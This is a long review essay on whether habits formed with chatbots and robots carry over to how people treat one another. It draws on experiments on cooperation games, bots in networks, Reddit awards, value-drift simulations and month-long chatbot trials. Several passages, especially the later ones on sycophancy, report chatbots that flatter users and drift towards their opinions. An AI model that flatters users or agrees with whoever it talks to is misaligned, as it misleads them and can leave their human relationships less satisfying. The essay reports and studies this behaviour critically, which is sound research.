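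In one study, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were then more supportive of plans to give factory workers meal-replacement shakes, house them in tiny capsule rooms and track their movements with wristbands (d = 0.38). In another study, of 651 people, those who read about a virtual therapist that responds to emotions attributed slightly less humanity to people in general than those who read about a medical diagnosis program (d = 0.17). Intelligence without apparent feeling did not have this effect.

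In another study, 280 people read an article that described AI as either good or poor at understanding emotions. They then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. Of those who had read that AI is good at understanding emotions, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as indifference to the workers, but the enthusiastic article about AI may also have made a technology company more attractive.

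The strongest support for assimilation comes from an experiment with 451 participants in which the effect reversed. The dancing robot again led participants to attribute less humanity to people (d = 0.32). But when the robot was also described as having X-ray and thermal vision, the dancing version led them to attribute more (d = −0.37). The robot was now so unlike a person that participants apparently used it as a contrast. This reversal is hard to explain if they merely felt threatened by a superior machine. However, participants in these four studies only watched or read about machines, and conversation may have a different effect.

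The experiments have conflicting implications for how human a machine should seem. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people would feel more empathy for a more humanlike machine, which should reduce the harm to later cooperation. Kim and McGill's results imply that the same machine could make people think less of one another. Both could be right, since Harrell and Traeger measured cooperation with a particular partner and Kim and McGill measured attitudes to people in general. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to vary how human a machine seems and measure both outcomes in the same participants.

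### When behaviour outlasts its reason

A habit, unlike a passing frame of mind, should continue after the reason for it has gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. Participants decided whether to accept offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants rejected unfair offers more often, even though rejection cost them money and even when they could not benefit from the trained AI themselves.

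WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 people playing for $1 to $6. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI still rejected unfair offers more often than the others.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual. That is plausible, but participants played the same game both times, so they may have remembered their earlier approach and repeated it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a habit can last than that it can spread to other situations. Such a change need not be for the worse, since these participants became less willing to accept unfairness. The participants' motives are unclear, and Kool told the university that they may not have been thinking about the AI's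 future behaviour.

People can also lose a habit because a machine has made it unnecessary. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023) describes experiments led by Hirokazu Shirado in which people repeatedly played chicken, with two cars heading towards each other. Some could leave swerving to an automatic system. When they later drove without it, they were less likely to take turns giving way and crashed more often. Automatic steering is not a social partner, so a change in how people treat one another does not prove that they responded to the machine socially.

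Language can carry over too. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomised studies in which people reused an AI's phrases when they later talked to one another, even in person and with the AI gone. The researchers accounted for the vocabulary that people would share anyway from working on the same task. This is good evidence that people can carry something learned from a machine over to a different partner in a different medium, which norm leakage requires. But picking up a phrase is easier than becoming less polite, and other people are unlikely to object to it.

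### From cruelty to character

Philosophers worried about this kind of carry-over long before chatbots. Immanuel Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. In his example, a man shoots a dog too old to serve him. Kant thought the man did the dog no wrong, since it cannot reason, but damaged in himself the kindness he owed to other people.

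Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the argument to robots. She suggested that societies might have reason to protect lifelike robots from abuse, much as they protect animals, partly because people who get used to mistreating something lifelike may become less sensitive to the suffering of living things. Robots need not feel anything for this argument to work, but people must respond to them as if they did, and repeatedly ignoring that response must weaken it.

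The comparison with animals is imperfect, because a dog can suffer. Someone who beats a dog has to disregard pain he knows or suspects is there, while someone who insults a voice assistant may be certain it feels none. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes an analysis of people's conversations with an early chatbot, Jabberwacky. Insults and sexual remarks were far more common and aggressive than in conversations between people, but the analysts concluded that users knew their words were harmless. Some of the abuse may also be a joke or a way to let off steam.

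Abusing a machine doesn't necessarily change how people treat each other if they can keep the two contexts apart. The same article compares the worry to earlier fears that violent video games make players violent, which researchers have since largely reassessed. It also cites a finding that people who were abusive about robots were more abusive on Twitter in general. The researchers who found this attributed it to antisocial tendencies those people already had, rather than to carry-over.

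Kant's argument, in this form, is a prediction about what cruelty does to people, so evidence can count against it. A separate objection is that enjoying simulated cruelty reveals a bad character, whether or not it makes that character worse, but this gives no reason to expect harm to other people. The experiments on cooperation and judgement do not settle whether the prediction is true, because their participants were demanding or selfish towards machines, but hardly cruel.

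Behaviour towards machines may carry over to people most easily when others are listening. Insulting a female-voiced assistant in an empty room hurts nobody, but someone who overhears the insult may take it as a sign that it's acceptable to speak to women that way. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* presents this as a more plausible route to harm than a change in the speaker, since listeners often can't tell whether the insult is a joke.

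Children are the most common example. Christakis, for example, worries about children who bark orders at voice assistants, but cites no experiment on this. Children may be more susceptible than adults, who learned their manners before they had such devices, and children have conformed to robots in experiments where adults did not. But repeating a robot's wrong answer is different from being rude to a parent, and parents can correct rudeness when they hear it. Gu and colleagues call evidence on children's development especially important.

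Courtesy might also carry over. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that AI could train people to communicate more clearly and politely, and Gu and colleagues allow that some users may practise patience or empathy with a chatbot. So far, though, the evidence for good influence is limited to cooperation and fairness in games. A chatbot that is never annoying might even give its users less practice at being patient than other people do.

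### How long, how much and where

Tey and colleagues measured people's judgements immediately after the conversation, and Harrell and Traeger's participants typically finished the whole study in 10 to 13 minutes. How long the effects last matters because Gu and colleagues argue that small effects could add up over many daily interactions. Whether they do depends on how much of each effect remains when the next conversation begins.

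A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each evening's conversation makes the woman harsher by 0.24 standard deviations, and that a fraction f of the accumulated effect is left by the following evening. After many evenings, her harshness straight after a conversation settles at

0.24 / (1 − f).

If a tenth of the effect remains each day, the total never rises above 0.27, and by the next evening it has almost gone. If half remains, the limit is 0.48, and if nine tenths remain, it is 2.4, a change so large that everyone around her would notice. The experiments provide no estimate of f, so the effect could be harmless and wear off overnight, or it could be serious. If it wears off quickly, a simple precaution would be to wait a while between using a chatbot and judging someone's work, as Tey and colleagues suggest. The woman could, for example, put off ringing her brother until the next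 morning.

The calculation assumes that every conversation has the same effect, but the tenth evening might have less effect than the first, and ordinary conversations with people might undo some of the change. Researchers therefore also need to measure how the effect varies with how much and how often someone uses a machine. In Tey's experiments, participants' experience with chatbots did not alter the effect. This does not rule out a lasting habit, because a heavy user with such a habit might judge Taylor harshly even after working with Alex.

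Evidence from ordinary life is also missing. Nearly all these experiments involved strangers online who would never meet again. People have much stronger reasons to be considerate towards a colleague or a brother, who can complain and whom they will see again. Gu and colleagues recommend field studies that track people's use of AI and how they speak to others. They warn that messaging apps had already made communication shorter and more direct, so growing curtness would not by itself show that chatbots were responsible. A convincing study would randomly assign people to different kinds and amounts of chatbot use over several months, include a no-AI control group, and ask friends or colleagues to rate how participants treated them.

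According to Yasseri and colleagues, carry-over in behaviour is not enough to establish a norm, but it can contribute to shared expectations if later encounters reinforce it and organisations build it into their practices. If the woman becomes curt with her brother, even permanently, and he objects, the family's norm is still intact until he and their relatives come to expect curtness.

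## How machines change norms across groups

The chatbot could help make curtness normal in the woman's family in several ways. Her niece might hear the woman speak curtly to her brother on the phone and copy her. Or the niece might stay polite but conclude that curtness is now normal in the family and stop objecting to it. Her expectations of other people would then change, even though her own behaviour would not. The chatbot could also influence each relative separately. If the woman, her brother and her niece all consult the same chatbot and it makes each of them slightly curter, the family could become curter without its members influencing one another.

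A model that talks to millions of people can change a society in this way even if its effect on each of them is tiny. Friends pull people in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out across a population, while a model with a consistent leaning pulls everyone the same way. Suppose a model shifted some attitude by 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects Shan and Zölitz found among students, in each of 10 million users. Few users would notice a change in themselves. But if the attitude follows a bell curve, the number of people with an extreme view, at least two standard deviations above the old average, would rise from about 228,000 to 256,000.

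### When a small effect spreads and when it dies out

Whether a change spreads from person to person depends on how much of it each person passes on. Suppose everyone who changes passes a tenth of their change to each of five new contacts. Together, those five change half as much as the first person did, their contacts change a quarter as much, and the total never exceeds twice the original change. If people passed on three tenths instead, each new group of contacts would change 1.5 times as much in total as the group before, and the effect would grow until there were no new people to reach. Someone three steps away would still change by less than 3% of the original amount, so an influence can be large across a population but undetectable in any one person.

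Influence doesn't always spread steadily. People may ignore a new habit until enough of their contacts have adopted it, and then adopt it all at once. Yasseri and colleagues cite research in which a committed minority triggered a change in a whole group's conventions. In simulations that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, bots that promoted an opinion gently spread it further than forceful ones did, because the gentle bots alienated fewer of their followers and their followers' friends.

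Most of the experiments on groups date from 2011 to 2020 and used machines that followed a few fixed rules. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested how far generosity spreads. Each game connected 24 players in a network where each could see what five neighbours did. Over ten rounds, the players decided how many points to give to pools they shared with those neighbours. In some games, the researchers secretly filled four of the places with programs that contributed either everything or nothing.

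People next to a generous program gave more, and people next to a selfish one gave less. The researchers then placed the generous programs in pairs, so that some people were two steps away from them. These people gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, so the generosity did not spread beyond direct neighbours. People next to two generous programs also gave less than people next to one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to take advantage.

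Influence travelled further in a game about colours. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20. Each person had to choose one of three colours that none of their neighbours had chosen. Groups often get stuck in this game because a choice that suits one player can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers added three bots to some of the networks and made some of them occasionally choose at random.

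Bots that behaved slightly randomly and had central positions shortened the median solution time by 55.6%, and helped most with hard puzzles. They made the task easier for their direct neighbours and also changed how people played with one another. Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior* reports that the researchers told some groups about the bots. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, the bots reduced conflicts even among people who knew about them.

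The two games probably gave different results because they reward different things. In the colour game, a player whose neighbour switches to the same colour has to respond, which may force another player to respond too. In the other game, nothing forces a player to match a neighbour's generosity. Suri and Watts also make this distinction. If it holds outside the laboratory, machines could spread conventions more easily than kindness. The expectation that relatives send a calm message before arguing in person is partly a convention, since anyone who ignores it causes immediate confusion.

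People may also be less willing to pass on what they learn from a machine. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe experiments in which people solved problems one after another, with an algorithm somewhere in the chain. Its unusual solutions helped the people directly after it, but the benefit did not last because people were more likely to copy human solutions than the algorithm's.

### Bots that changed how generous groups were

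In an experiment that Christakis describes, several thousand people played an online game in which they could keep their money or donate some of it to their neighbours, and the researchers doubled every donation. Two thirds of players were generous at first, but in groups with a few selfish bots that posed as humans, people eventually stopped cooperating altogether.

The selfish bots may not have caused all of the collapse in cooperation, because cooperation in such games usually declines even without bots. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people played in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. In groups without bots, the share of players who did so fell from 65% to 36%. Christakis's magazine account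 gives no comparison with groups that had no bots, so it is unclear how much of the collapse the selfish bots caused.

The 2020 experiment tested whether well-meaning bots, with no selfish ones present, could prevent the decline in cooperation. Setting a good example made no material difference. Groups became less cooperative even when 16 bots cooperated in every round or played tit for tat. Some bots had more success by giving people extra chances to change who their neighbours were. The table shows the share of people who cooperated, with eight groups in each condition.

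| What the bots did | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Offered to make or break connections at random | 67% | 68% |
| Offered connections to people who had cooperated | 70% | 32% |
| Offered to break connections with people who had not cooperated | 60% | 79% |

Introducing people to cooperators failed because it also helped selfish players find generous ones. Dropping selfish neighbours left people in surroundings where cooperation benefited them, and some previously selfish players changed their behaviour. This worked even when people knew which neighbours were bots. A single bot with five connections also raised cooperation when it could switch between breaking connections and making new ones.

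These bots changed norms by changing who interacted with whom. A chatbot does something similar when it advises a user to see less of a relative. But the bots had an exact record of who had been selfish in the previous round, while the chatbot has only the user's account and often agrees with it. Advice that made strangers in a game more cooperative could cut the user off from a relative who had done little wrong.

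### Robots that changed how people talked

Conversation is closer to what people now do with machines, and at least one robot has changed how people converse. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) studied 51 groups, each made up of three people and a small humanoid robot. According to Cosmos' *Robotic feelings?*, each group worked together on tablets to build efficient railway routes over 30 rounds. At the end of each round, the robot stayed silent, made a neutral remark about the game, or said something that made it seem vulnerable, such as apologising for a mistake and adding that robots make mistakes too.

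People in groups with the apologetic robot talked more with one another, consoled teammates who made mistakes and laughed together more often. The robot's remarks affected how people treated each other as well as how they treated the robot. The robot may have shown people that admitting a mistake was safe, which would be a change in expectations, or it may just have lightened the mood. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that such experiments compare one machine with another. These comparisons do not show whether a person who apologised would have had more influence than the robot, or whether the groups would have talked just as freely without a machine.

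A robot's support can also replace support that people would otherwise give each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* reports an experiment in which two members of a team formed an in-group and a third was an outsider. When a robot encouraged the outsider, the outsider spoke more. But the other two gave the outsider fewer of the small responses, such as "yeah" or "right", that show someone is listening. Perhaps they felt that the robot's encouragement was enough. Similarly, relatives who know that a woman talks to a chatbot every evening might ask her less often how she is.

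### Awards from people and bots on Reddit

Laboratory games leave out most of what competes for people's attention in ordinary life. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a machine's influence on Reddit, a discussion site where bots have long been common. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments that fairly inexperienced users had made in 12 communities offering advice or general knowledge. A control group received nothing, and the other users received an award worth one dollar.

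The award appeared as a badge that anyone could see, but only the recipient saw who had sent it and why. Two automated accounts sent the awards. One looked like an ordinary person's account, and the other introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. About 270 users received each of the eight combinations of sender and reason.

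Oda and colleagues expected bots to have more influence when they praised logic or drew lots, and apparent humans to have more when they praised empathy or morals. They compared each user's behavior in the 12 hours after the award with that user's behavior in the week before. They measured how much people wrote, their tone and vocabulary, and how many votes and replies they got.

The results were mostly null. No award made people write more than the control group, and the awards' influence did not depend on the sender as the researchers had predicted. People did send more private replies to the apparent human than to the bot, usually to say thank you, so at least some had noticed who sent the award. People who won the bot's lottery wrote less afterwards, and in a less positive tone. When an apparent human praised someone's morals, that person's later contributions received more votes.

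Even these effects may be due to chance. Eight kinds of award and nine measures of behaviour allowed 72 comparisons with the control group. If the awards had no effect, about 3.6 of these would be statistically significant by chance, and the paper describes four. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results, and they acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under a stricter test. Users who replied to the apparent human's moral praise wrote more than the control group, but anyone who replied was online after the award, so the comparison favours them.

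There was also little sign that the awards' influence spread. The message was private, so it could affect other users only by changing the recipient's behaviour, which it hardly did. The researchers had considered adding public comments written by GPT-4, which would have tested how praise affects onlookers, but they dropped the idea because the comments were too generic to pass as human. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small, one-off gesture from a machine changes little on a busy website, but it does not test whether public comments from machines change what people regard as normal.

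Other research has found more influence online. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit in which people who replied to joke bots echoed the bots' words and mood. Christakis describes an experiment in which the political scientist Kevin Munger used bots to respond to people who had sent racist abuse. Under certain circumstances, a reminder that the target was a human being with feelings reduced the sender's racist language for more than a month. Munger's bots told people they had broken a norm, whereas the awards on Reddit were for what people were already doing.

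### A simulation of changing values

No experiment has followed a whole population and its assistants for years, so researchers have turned to simulation. The simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tracks 60 values for each of 1,000 users. At every step, each value changes according to this rule:

new V = V + s(N − V) + w(E − V) + α(M − V) + a small random change

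V is the user's current value and N is the average value among the user's neighbours. E is the value that would currently serve the user best, and people move towards it as they learn from feedback. M is the assistant's estimate of the user's value. s, w and α set the strength of each pull, and the paper calls α "alignment strength".

Suppose that one of the woman's values runs from −1, where family duty comes first, to +1, where independence does. She is now at 0.20, down from a higher value last year, and her relatives average 0.00. Her mother has fallen ill, so a value of −0.40 would suit her circumstances best. Her assistant still has her at 0.50. With the paper's default strengths and no random change, one step looks like this:

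| Source of the pull | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.05 × (0.00 − 0.20) | −0.010 |
| Learning from feedback | 0.05 × (−0.40 − 0.20) | −0.030 |
| Assistant | 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.20) | +0.030 |
| Total | | −0.010 |

She moves to 0.19, but without the assistant she would have moved to 0.16. Meanwhile, the assistant corrects a tenth of its error and lowers its estimate to 0.47. This correction rate, λ, is 0.1 by default.

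If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user's values end up lagging behind them by a constant distance. The paper's equations imply that the assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, which doubles it at the default settings. Compared with having no assistant, the lag would be six times as long if the assistant's influence were five times as strong, but only 20% longer if it instead learned five times as fast.

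A sudden change in circumstances has a similar effect. In one 150-step simulation, users with a weak assistant (α = 0.1) soon recovered, while users with a strong one (α = 0.5) stayed far from the values that would have served them best and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. These users would eventually catch up if nothing else changed, according to the paper's own equations, although the paper describes them as trapped. At the default settings, their distance from the best values would in the long run halve about every 90 steps, compared with about every 30 for users with the weak assistant.

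An extension of the simulation comes closer to explaining norms because it lets circumstances depend on what people value, as laws and institutions do. If people hold on to old values, institutions also change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change. For example, if institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from feedback, society changes at half its natural speed without assistants and at a third of that natural speed with them.

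Several of these findings follow almost directly from the assumptions:

- **The assistant only looks back.** It knows what the user used to value and nothing about the world, so it can only slow the user's adaptation. A real assistant might tell the woman what her mother's illness will involve and help her to adapt sooner.
- **Change is always for the better.** The simulation treats a user who lags behind as worse off. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would protect them, as the paper acknowledges.
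- **The pull grows with the error.** The more an assistant misjudges its user, the harder it pulls. Real people might ignore an assistant that was obviously out of date.
- **Leaving doesn't help.** Users rely less on an assistant that no longer fits them, but in the basic version this does not weaken its influence on their values.

The simulation is most useful for showing which quantities researchers should measure. Nobody yet knows how large α is for a real chatbot, or whether it is above zero for values.

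### Do people become more alike?

Many people worry that a few widely used models will make everyone sound and think the same. The evidence is strongest for language. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading text that ChatGPT helped to write, but a later version of the paper found a similar rise in podcast conversations, which people are less likely to script.

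AI help can also make people's writing more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that short stories by people who got ideas from a language model resembled one another more than stories by people who did not. Yasseri and colleagues note that if ten people in a group write proposals with the same model, the proposals may contain fewer different ideas than ten people would produce without it.

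However, a change in words is weak evidence of a change in values. Someone who says "delve" instead of "dig" has not changed their view of what matters. Similar stories may only show that the writers got their ideas from the same source, in which case the stories would vary again once the writers worked alone. Some words do carry a judgement, and if the woman began to call her brother's requests "boundary violations", she would be condemning them as she described them. But she might only have found a new name for an old resentment. A change in how she judged cases where the phrase never came up would be better evidence.

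Machines may not necessarily make people more alike. The small convergence in self-descriptions after conversations with GPT-4o came from a single model with a fairly constant personality. Padmakumar and He, in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the base model. So the loss of variety may come partly from how developers train a model. Machines can also introduce new ideas. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an analysis of 71 years of professional Go, which suggests that AlphaGo led players to new strategies after 2016. But if every player studies the same program, those strategies can become standard.

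The DeepMind simulation helps separate the effects of personalised assistants from those of assistants with shared values. In this example, two groups have circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1. The table shows where the first group settles when feedback and any other influences present each have a strength of 0.05. The second group settles equally far on the other side of zero.

| Do the groups influence each other? | Do all assistants promote the same middle value? | Where the first group settles |
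|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.33 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

Assistants that promote a developer's values can thus halve the difference between two groups that never meet. Purely personal assistants don't have this effect. Once circumstances settle, each assistant's estimate of its user's values catches up with those values, and the assistant stops influencing the user. Until then, it pulls the user towards their own past values, which slows their drift towards their neighbours' values. Personal assistants could still make people more alike if they learned from one another's output, because users would then influence each other through their assistants.

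Commercial chatbots combine both kinds of influence. Developers train them to follow common principles, but Jiang and colleagues found that the chatbots also tend to drift towards the opinions of whoever is talking to them. The woman and her brother might therefore start using the same phrases about respect and healthy communication while each becomes more certain that the other is in the wrong.

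## What weeks and months of use have been shown to change

A simulated user can complete 150 steps with an assistant in a few seconds, but following real people through as many is slow and expensive. Most experiments on machines' influence therefore last a single session, so they are a poor guide to how a year of evening conversations with a machine might change someone.

The calculation of how harsh the woman might become applies to any influence that builds up. If each conversation adds s to the effect, and a share r of the effect survives until the next conversation, the total after n conversations is

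s(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

which approaches s / (1 − r). Suppose that s is 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for a one-session experiment with a few hundred people to detect. With one conversation a day, the totals would be:

| Share that survives each day | After 5 days | After 4 weeks | After a year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.95 | 2.0 |

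In this illustration, a five-day study would find almost the same effect from an influence that will always stay small as from one that could transform someone within a year. A better way to estimate r is to measure people again after they stop using the agent. Two weeks later, 23% of the effect would remain if r were 0.9, and 87% if it were 0.99.

The formula no longer holds if people get used to the machine or if friends and relatives push back.

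### Learning a machine's bias round by round

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, a biased algorithm's influence built up, though within a single session. The algorithm had learned its bias from people. Half the sets of faces were more sad and half were more happy, but the first 50 people to judge them answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

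The participants who later worked alongside the network gave a first judgement before they saw its answer, so they could not simply copy it. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in their first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the sixth and last.

The network exaggerated the original bias because the people who trained it had been inconsistent. When a picture gives few clues about how people will judge it, the safest guess is the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same slight lean, it did not exaggerate the bias at all.

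People who worked with another person's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased, partly because the human answers were less biased and less consistent, and partly because people learned more readily from something they thought was an AI. When participants believed the network was a person, their rate of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3%.

The same kind of learning can be useful. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm and more biased after working with a biased one. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

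By the last block of the faces experiment, participants had closed about three quarters of the gap between their original rate and the network's. This suggests a different limit from s / (1 − r). If people learn by moving towards a machine's answers, they should stop once they agree with it. The bias could grow further only if developers trained a new network on the more biased human answers.

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether AI-generated images could strengthen a social stereotype. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. People who saw them became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. The experiments do not show how much of any learned bias remained the next day.

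### Accepting chatbots as confidants

People's views of chatbots themselves can change within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, similar to those in the woman's conversations about her brother. Each participant used one of three versions of the model: one with no personal information about them, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

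Before the first session and after the last, participants rated how acceptable it was for people to use chatbots in various ways. Average acceptance rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Participants also felt closer to the model with each session, whichever version they used.

Personalisation made little difference, though it slightly reduced some of the changes in what people found acceptable. For instance, at the end of the week, people whose model had access to earlier conversations were less accepting of chatbots as a source of advice or care than people whose model did not.

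In Akbulut and colleagues' control condition, the version without personal information, everyone still talked to a chatbot, so the study had no control group that didn't use AI. Even so, repeating the questions probably doesn't explain a rise of 0.74 points in five days. A more serious concern is that people who had just been paid to spend a week confiding in a chatbot may have been reluctant to call this unacceptable. The researchers did not repeat the questions a month later.

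These are also personal views and not yet shared norms, and someone can accept friendship with a chatbot without changing how they think people should treat one another.

The study found some signs of an effect on human relationships. At the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, after allowing for how comfortable they had been at the start. The paper reports that comfort with human advisers fell, except among people whose model had the questionnaire profile. But the main analysis compares chatbots with people at the end of the study, so it doesn't show how large the fall was.

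A longer trial found a similar shift in preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 981 people who talked with ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. People who discussed personal topics came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for talking about personal issues, while people who discussed other topics did not. The researchers had assigned the topics at random, so the difference is good evidence that personal conversation caused the shift.

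In two experiments, Shi and colleagues also asked people to choose between a human and an AI for sharing an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Those who got the AI became more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had asked for a human. So someone who turns to a chatbot only because her friends are asleep may become more likely to choose one when they are awake.

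### Satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether a chatbot's approval changes how people feel about friends and family. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally go to for advice. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

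The main study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which approved of users so readily that the neutral version needed a second step to remove approving language from its replies.

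People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). They still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot as a source of advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's (d = 0.19). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and did not feel significantly less understood by other people.

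Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing others with their chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller difference tended to be less satisfied. On this account, the woman's brother might be as understanding as before but seem less so compared with a chatbot that always understands. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the comparison directly, and someone who was disappointed in her friends for other reasons might also rate the chatbot more favourably.

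The no-AI group should have shown whether using a chatbot left people less satisfied than using none. But its members completed only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked satisfaction and preferred advisers every week. The paper's main results leave this group out and compare only the chatbots. They establish that the sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied than the neutral one did, but this may have been because the neutral chatbot improved people's social lives and the sycophantic one did not.

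In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and they considered that person's point of view just as much. Cheng and colleagues had found large effects on people's willingness to repair a relationship, but they did not test a neutral chatbot, so criticism from their comparison chatbot may explain part of the effect. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so this remains a guess.

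### Loneliness and well-being

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports one of the few trials that compared AI use with a proper non-AI activity. The trial randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end of the trial.

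With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only effects larger than about d = 0.45. A large effect from three weeks' use is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The people who saw Replika as most humanlike also reported the largest effects on their relationships, usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano argue that seeing a chatbot as humanlike allows its influence to carry over to human relationships. But in the control group, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported larger social effects from them, so some participants may simply have given higher ratings to everything. On the more detailed scale of social health, seeing Replika as humanlike made no significant difference.

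The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues analysed was originally a study of loneliness. It compared nine combinations of topic and format, including text and two kinds of voice. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported, for example, that people who used voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people who used text. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions, so the earlier differences are weak evidence.

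People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more. On average, loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that they can't rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause, because the study had no group that went without a chatbot.

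### Warm and cold chatbots over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm and personal, with jokes, apparent emotions and interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

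People got used to the warm chatbots. In the first session, they rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations was about 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, and it rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. People can evidently tire of a chatbot's company without becoming less attached to it, so getting used to it may not protect them from its influence.

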